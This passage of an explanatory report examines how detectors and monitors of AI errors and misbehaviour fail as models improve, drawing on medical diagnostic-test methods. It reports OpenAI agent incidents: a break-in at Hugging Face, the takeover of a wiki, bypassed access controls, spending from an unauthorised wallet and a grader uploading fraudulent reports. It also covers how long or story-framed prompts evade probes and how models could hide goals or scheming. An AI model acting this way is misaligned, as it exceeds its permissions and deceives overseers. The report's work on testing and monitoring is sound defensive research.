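| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 22.4% | 68.2% |

Retraining largely fixed the detector's trouble with code, so that trouble came mostly from unfamiliarity. But training on Gemini's mathematics solutions hardly improved the detector's performance on them, as we would expect if Gemini's errors were harder to find.

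But F1 also depends on how much of each solution is wrong. A detector that flags 70% of faulty tokens and 5% of correct ones has an F1 of 65% if 10% of tokens are faulty, but 42% if 3% are. Shorter errors could therefore explain the whole gap between the two models, even if the detector flagged the same share of faulty tokens in both models' solutions. AUROC for Gemini's solutions would help settle this, but Min and colleagues report it only for GPT-4o-mini's. A stronger solver also doesn't always cause a drop. The original detector still performed well on mathematics by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B.

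The researchers' data filtering probably removed some of the subtlest errors. They discarded training solutions that had a wrong final answer but in which the other models had found no error. The mathematics test set had a similar gap. A solution counted as flawed only if GPT-5 or o3 had marked an error, and as sound only if neither had and the final answer was right, so a solution with a wrong answer but no marked error belonged to neither group.

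### Training on planted subtle errors

Developers who can't find enough hard errors can make their own. Planted errors may be useful for training if they are subtle and varied enough, even though they made some benchmarks misleadingly easy. *HalluPeer* used this approach with peer reviews of scientific papers. The model Qwen3-32B rewrote sentences in human reviews to introduce specific mistakes, such as changing a number or attributing a result to the wrong method. The researchers then trained detectors to find the altered reviews.

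Existing checkers were close to guessing on this task, with 51% to 52% accuracy on whole reviews. As a detector, Qwen3-32B was 63% accurate when given only instructions and 90% accurate after training on planted errors.

The trained detectors scored about the same when other models planted the errors, which suggests that they had not merely learned Qwen's writing style. But every model followed the same instructions and list of error types, so the test changed which model planted the errors without making them subtler.

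The test on real reviews was more demanding. Two experts had found its 20 errors without seeing any detector's output.

| Detector | Errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 sound reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, instructions only | 19 | 337 (29.5%) |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 (22.1%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, instructions only | 20 | 376 (33.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, instructions only | 17 | 3 (0.3%) |

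Catching all 20 errors is weak evidence, because the trained detector's true sensitivity could still be only 83%. The same model caught 19 before training, and the one extra catch could easily be luck. The drop in false alarms is much better established because it rests on 1,141 reviews. Even so, most of the trained detector's flags were false, whereas Opus 4.7, with no special training, was right on 17 of its 20 flags.

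The 20 errors may also be easier to find than average, because the experts could have overlooked subtler ones. And the errors were in human reviews, so the test provides little evidence about errors by a newer language model.

The trained detector raised false alarms more often on real reviews than on the planted test. Its false positive rate was 22% on the real reviews, while its published scores on planted errors from the same conference imply a rate of about 13%. One possible reason is that the researchers planted errors only in reviews that agreed closely with the overall assessment of the paper. The unaltered versions of those reviews may have contained fewer odd but legitimate comments.

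Planted errors can be subtle. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) inserted false structures into restored brain scans. Two experts asked to tell the altered scans from ordinary restorations were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers report that detectors trained on such images also work on real restoration failures.

The difficulty of planted errors may affect how useful they are. For *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) had strong models write plausible but wrong lines of code, and three weaker models judge whether each was correct. Each training example helped most where the judges disagreed about the wrong line. However, they were training a model to write code, and it saw only the correct lines. The judges' disagreement may have identified places in the code that were useful to learn from, but nobody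 has shown that a detector would benefit in the same way.

### When easy examples are enough

Training on easy errors is most likely to be enough when hard errors leave the same kind of evidence, only fainter or in a more difficult problem. A detector that has learned to check algebra on school problems may find a wrong sign in an olympiad solution. It is unlikely to have learned to look for a missing case, because a missing case leaves no faulty line like the ones it trained on.

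The detector must also be able to understand the hard problem. Training on labelled easy examples can help it use knowledge it already has, but can't teach it mathematics it hasn't learned. This is a reason to build detectors on strong, recent models, even when the labelled errors come from older ones.

Labels transfer better if they record whether a statement is true, as with a false citation, which is false whichever model wrote it. They transfer less well if they record whether a weak model could use the statement. For example, an automatic label for a step in a proof can change depending on which model tries to finish the proof.

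A modest number of hard examples may make up for much of what easy ones lack, as in the calculation with two signals. One promising source is the solutions that Min and colleagues' filter discarded, which had a wrong final answer but no mistake that automatic annotators found. An expert would have to check the answer key and then locate the error.

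## How should detectors be tested and used when models keep improving?

A detector trained on hard errors may still miss the next model's errors, so testing has to continue. Medical researchers have dealt with spectrum bias for decades, and many of their methods would work for AI detectors too.

### What medicine did about spectrum bias

Medical researchers often evaluate a test in stages. *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics* describes a scheme that first compares patients who have obvious disease with healthy controls. This stage needs few people, and a test that does badly even on these easy cases isn't worth pursuing. If the test does well, researchers run a larger study on the kind of people doctors would use it on.

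Years can pass between the two studies, so *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* (Bibiza‐Freiwald, Vach and Zapf, 2025) describes a way to combine them. Researchers recruit from the ordinary population from the start. Partway through, they add enough known cases to make the sick and healthy groups equal in size, then take an early look at the results. They may abandon the test then but may not declare it a success, because the added cases could be unusually clear. If the study continues, they leave the added cases out of the final analysis. In one invented example, sensitivity is 89% at the early look, when 80 of the 90 cases are additions, and 82% at the end.

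Developers could likewise use errors from older models to reject a detector early, but those errors are not enough to approve it for a new model.

Researchers have also agreed on what a study of a diagnostic test should report. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items. These include the range of severity among people who have the disease, the other diagnoses among people who don't, how the researchers recruited participants, whether they chose the threshold in advance and what they did with unclear results. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added or modified 18 items for AI-based tests, on topics such as the datasets and the AI system's evaluation and fairness.

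Reviewers use a separate checklist, QUADAS, to judge how far to trust other people's studies. The current version, QUADAS-3, appeared in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now describe the ideal study for their question and then judge each accuracy figure separately, whereas in the previous version they judged each study as a whole. This approach would suit an AI paper that reports one score for planted errors and another for natural ones.

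These standards have improved reporting a little. After the first version of STARD in 2003, studies reported 1.4 more items on average. The journal *Radiology* made the checklist mandatory in 2016. *Has the quality of reporting improved* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023) compared 39 of the journal's studies from 2015 with 27 from 2019. The median number of items reported rose from 18.0 to 19.5 of the 29 scored.

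| Share of studies in *Radiology* | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Report how they selected patients (consecutive, random or by convenience) | 56% | 93% |
| Report other diagnoses among people without the disease | 59% | 74% |
| Report the severity of disease | 90% | 85% |
| Report how they handled unclear results | 28% | 22% |
| Report a full table of test results against true status | 5% | 11% |
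| Collected their data prospectively | 59% | 41% |

The last row covers how researchers ran the studies rather than how they reported them, and it shows no improvement. The figure fell, but with so few studies that may be due to chance. *Design-related bias in studies investigating diagnostic tests for venous thromboembolic diseases*, a 2024 review, still found serious weaknesses in studies of tests for blood clots, and suggests that these can bias the accuracy figures. The evidence therefore shows better reporting, but not more reliable accuracy figures. Full reporting does let readers see when a study covered only severe cases.

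### A test for each new model

A test of an error detector should start with a random sample of the newest model's output on the kind of work the detector will check. Sampling only conversations with unhappy users may turn up more errors, but it would include too few of the ones users don't notice. OpenAI reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour, but its AI judges also found problems that users apparently hadn't noticed. Collections of known incidents have the same weakness. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, for example, includes 24 cases from public documents, all of which somebody had noticed and written about.

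Reviewers should then decide which outputs contain errors and grade how subtle each error is, without seeing the detector's results, much like the doctors in the dipstick study. The grades must not depend on the detector, because if "subtle" meant "missed by the detector", the detector's sensitivity to subtle errors would be zero by definition.

One solution is to grade errors by how much work a person needs to do to expose them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) does this for faulty references, most of them planted. Its easiest tier includes invented identifiers, which a single lookup exposes, and its hardest includes titles that differ from a real paper's by only a word or two. Most of the language models tested caught nearly every error in the easiest tier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of all errors, and its misses were concentrated among nearly correct titles and swapped authors.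 Kim and colleagues left their own checker out of the ranking because they had developed it alongside the tiers.

The next step is to set the threshold so that the detector flags a fixed share of the new model's error-free outputs, such as 1%. Sensitivity should then be reported separately for each grade of error, because a single overall figure would change with the mix of grades. The false positive rate should also be split by type of output, because error-free outputs that resemble errors cause more false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that the probe Google DeepMind's researchers chose for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity.

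Developers should repeat all this at each release and also rerun the detector on the old model's outputs. If its results on those outputs have changed, the detector has changed. This can happen unintentionally when the detector is a language model that another company hosts. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of real references in May 2026 and 15% in September.

A detector can also go out of date without changing. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41% to 76% on references that included papers from 2024 and 2025, because it tended to flag papers it didn't recognise. A test that measured only sensitivity would miss this increase.

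### How many outputs to check

If a share $b$ of outputs contain an error, reviewers have to check about $100/b$ outputs to find 100 errors. A sample of that size may contain fewer than 100, so the table also shows how many outputs they need to check for a 95% chance of finding at least 100.

| Base rate | Outputs to check, on average | Outputs for a 95% chance | Sound outputs in the average sample |
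|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | about 580 | 400 |
| 5% | 2,000 | about 2,340 | 1,900 |
| 0.5% | 20,000 | about 23,500 | 19,900 |

A sensitivity measured on $n$ errors has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{n}}.$$

If a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, measured on 100 errors, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 6 points either side. Bibiza‐Freiwald and colleagues use the same arithmetic to plan a study of 500 people, 20% of whom have the disease.

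Reporting sensitivity separately for each grade of subtlety requires checking many more outputs. If a fifth of the errors are subtle, a sample of 100 errors includes only 20 subtle ones, and a measured sensitivity of 50% on those 20 could be off by 22 percentage points either way. If 5% of outputs contain an error, finding 100 subtle errors means checking 10,000 outputs, which would take more than 800 hours at five minutes each.

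Comparing two releases is harder still, because researchers need about 290 errors from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. A developer who tests on 100 errors per release could easily miss a gradual decline.

When errors are common, a test set may have too few sound outputs to measure the false positive rate precisely. If a detector flags four of 400 sound outputs, or 1%, its true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%. Sound outputs are usually easy to add.

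### Errors that no detector flags

To save time, a company might have people review only the outputs that its detectors flag. It can then measure how many flags are correct but not the detectors' sensitivity, because the reviewers never see the errors that the detectors missed. Medicine has the same problem. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that doctors choose whom to refer for a definitive test based partly on earlier test results, which biases estimates of those earlier tests' accuracy.

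The remedy is to audit a random sample of the unflagged outputs as well. Suppose a company runs several detectors on 100,000 outputs. At least one detector flags 2,000 of them, and reviewers confirm 600 errors among these. The reviewers then check 1,000 of the other 98,000 at random and find 4 errors. The estimated number of errors that every detector missed is

$$98{,}000 \times \frac{4}{1{,}000} = 392,$$

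which makes the detectors' combined sensitivity $600/(600+392)$, or 60%. Four errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 37% to 85%. If the reviewers checked 10,000 unflagged outputs and found 40 errors, the range would narrow to between 53% and 68%.

The unflagged outputs could still contain errors even if the sample had none. If a share $p$ of unflagged outputs are wrong, the probability of finding no errors in a sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. If all 1,000 sampled outputs were correct, the other 97,000 could still contain nearly 300 errors, and the detector's sensitivity could be as low as 67%.

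The audit also counts only the errors that reviewers recognise. If they noticed 60% of the errors in their sample, the real number of missed errors would be about 650, and the detectors' combined sensitivity would be 48%. Reviewers can measure the share they notice by having a second person spend much longer on some of the outputs.

A cheaper method uses the overlap between two detectors, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If detectors A and B miss errors independently, B should catch the same share of A's errors as of all errors. So if A catches $n_A$ errors, B catches $n_B$ and both catch $m$ of them, the total is about

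$$\hat N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m}.$$

But detectors tend to miss the same errors, which makes $m$ too large and the estimate too low. In the next example, each detector catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and their misses are independent within each kind.

| | Obvious | Subtle | All errors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number of errors | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Each detector catches | 450 | 100 | 550 |
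| Both detectors catch | 405 | 20 | 425 |
| Estimate from the overlap | 500 | 500 | 712 |

The combined estimate is nearly 300 too low, although the separate estimates are exactly right. Both detectors catch obvious errors easily, so B is more likely than average to catch an error that A has caught. Grading errors by subtlety fixes the problem here.

Grading can't correct for errors that neither detector is able to catch. Suppose 200 of the 500 subtle errors are like this, and each detector catches a third of the other 300, again independently. Each still catches 100, but both now catch about 33 of the same errors, so the overlap method estimates 300 subtle errors instead of 500. Only an audit of unflagged output can find the missing 200, and then only if the reviewers use evidence that the detectors lack, such as the full text of a source. The overlap estimate is therefore best treated as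 a minimum.

### Google DeepMind's probes in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* develops probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in real use. It trains most of them on short prompts, which are easier to work with, but Gemini's users can also paste in whole codebases. The paper therefore tests the probes on harmful requests placed inside very long prompts, and checks for false alarms on harmless prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens.

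| How the probe combines scores across the prompt | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (an attention probe) | 10% | 88% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores anywhere | 8% | 0% | 44% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |

The first two methods fail because the surrounding text dilutes the signal. A 100-token request makes up about one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely affects a plain average. Using the highest scores avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely in long prompts. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, the false positive rate would be 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. Averaging over short windows reduces the effect of a single odd token.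 Training directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

Google has since deployed probes based on this work. But the window-based probe still missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several messages and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge, missed 14% and 21% respectively. The best arrangement seemed to be letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

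A good result on test data can be badly misleading. Someone who tested the attention probe only on short prompts would have expected it to miss one attack in ten, but it missed almost nine in ten of the long ones. This isn't direct evidence about better models making subtler errors, because the attacks were users' requests rather than a model's errors, and the researchers constructed the long prompts.

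### How OpenAI's agent incidents came to light

OpenAI's published cases of AI misbehaviour give some evidence of how monitoring works in practice. The company had described 19 cases by 16 October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

It isn't clear how many of these cases an automatic monitor found and how many a person did. Two of the year's best-known incidents became known in different ways. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI detected the unexpected behaviour itself, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In the other, agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. Outside researchers made this public in September, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment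 disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed it.

Misbehaviour that is discovered late isn't necessarily subtle. In one of the cases that Forlini describes, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on 26 June, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers hadn't given it, and OpenAI found out in September. Both agents questioned in their chain of thought whether they should be doing this, so a monitor that read their reasoning would have had strong evidence of the misbehaviour.

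Some misbehaviour may have been missed because it wasn't monitored. After the incidents, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic, so it had presumably covered only part of that traffic before. A monitor with 90% sensitivity that covers half of the traffic catches 45% of the misbehaviour. Monitoring could be fast where it was in place. AiNews describes a system in which GPT-5.4 reads the full record of each session by OpenAI's internal coding agents, including the reasoning, and rates its severity within 30 minutes.

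Automatic graders also failed in other ways. The one assessing the hospital-data task did not consistently mark the agent's wrong responses as wrong. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues, which gives staff another way to raise problems that monitors miss.

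Future cases may be harder to catch by reading a model's chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its own evaluations of its Astra model, found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

### What a silent detector shows

Companies may want to cite a detector's silence as evidence that a model is safe. How much this is worth depends on the detector's sensitivity to the particular fault in question. If the probability of a fault was $p$ before the test, then after a negative result it is

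$$\frac{p\,(1-\text{Se})}{p\,(1-\text{Se}) + (1-p)(1-\text{FPR})}.$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the detector's false positive rate is 2%:

| Sensitivity to this kind of goal | Chance of a hidden goal after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 6.4% |
| 5% | 9.7% |

The *Telling FIBS* probe achieved the lower two sensitivities on the median organism and on the organism that underperformed in mathematics. At 5% sensitivity, a negative result provides almost no information.

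Repeating the test helps only if the misses are independent. With a sensitivity of 40%, ten independent negative results would reduce the chance of a hidden goal to 0.08%. But if there is also a one-in-five chance that the detector is no more likely to flag a model with this kind of goal than a sound model, the chance of a hidden goal after ten negative results is 2.2%, about 27 times higher, and further repetition would barely lower it. For the same reason, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident lists as one of its lessons that security controls must be independent of one another.

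A well-tested detector can support a narrower claim. For example, if it caught 62 of 100 subtle errors in a random sample of a new model's code, at a false positive rate of 1%, a company could say the detector's sensitivity to such errors was probably between 52% and 71%. The company could also use the audit to put an upper limit on the share of unflagged outputs that were wrong. The claim would apply only to that model, that kind of work and errors the reviewers could recognise.

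Human review is necessary partly because most flags are wrong when errors are rare. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of references were faulty, only one in every 6 to 10 flags from even the best independent checkers would be a real error. They recommend treating a flag as a reason for a person to check the reference, since it amounts to an accusation against a named author. But people also miss many errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, they missed most of the omissions. They also have less time per output as models produce more, and if they review only flagged outputs, they won't learn what the detectors miss.

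People also disagree about what to do with the problems that monitoring finds. When OpenAI described problems with an unreleased model in July 2026, its employee Dean Ball argued that the answer was careful measurement and monitoring. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, replied that a company that keeps patching the latest issue is sitting on a time bomb. Both can be right, because monitoring reduces the harm from faults it can detect but lets the rest through. A random audit would at least give some warning of the faults that monitoring misses.

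### Errors in AI-written safety research

AI companies increasingly use AI agents for safety research, so the evidence that a new model is safe may contain errors that are hard to spot. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. Besides the effect of training for reviewers' approval, they expect agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file *scheming_test.py*, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents may also rely on arguments that people can't follow.

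Even correct studies can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each provide some evidence that a model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail together, like ten negative results from a detector with a blind spot. In physics, later experiments usually expose such mistakes, but an error in a safety assessment might not become clear until a dangerous model is already in use.

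One reply is that human research contains errors too, which Bowkis and colleagues accept. Another is that reviewers can rerun an experiment or check a proof by computer, however subtle its author's mistakes. These checks work for much of the research, but not for judgements such as how far a result on a small model organism applies to a much more capable model.

Developers might instead train agents on easier tasks, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the agents also become reliable on harder judgements. But someone would need to be able to assess the harder judgements to confirm that this had worked. Developers could also break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, but some of the smaller questions would still be matters of judgement, and existing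 methods have no good way of combining answers that share the same uncertainties.

Researchers can test these approaches on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and measuring how much a method helps the non-experts. They also suggest using research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. In another proposed test, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers while another tried to find them with the agents' help. The results would be most useful if the second team reported what share of the errors it found at each level of subtlety. But the hidden errors would all be ones somebody had thought of, and the agents' own mistakes might be quite different.
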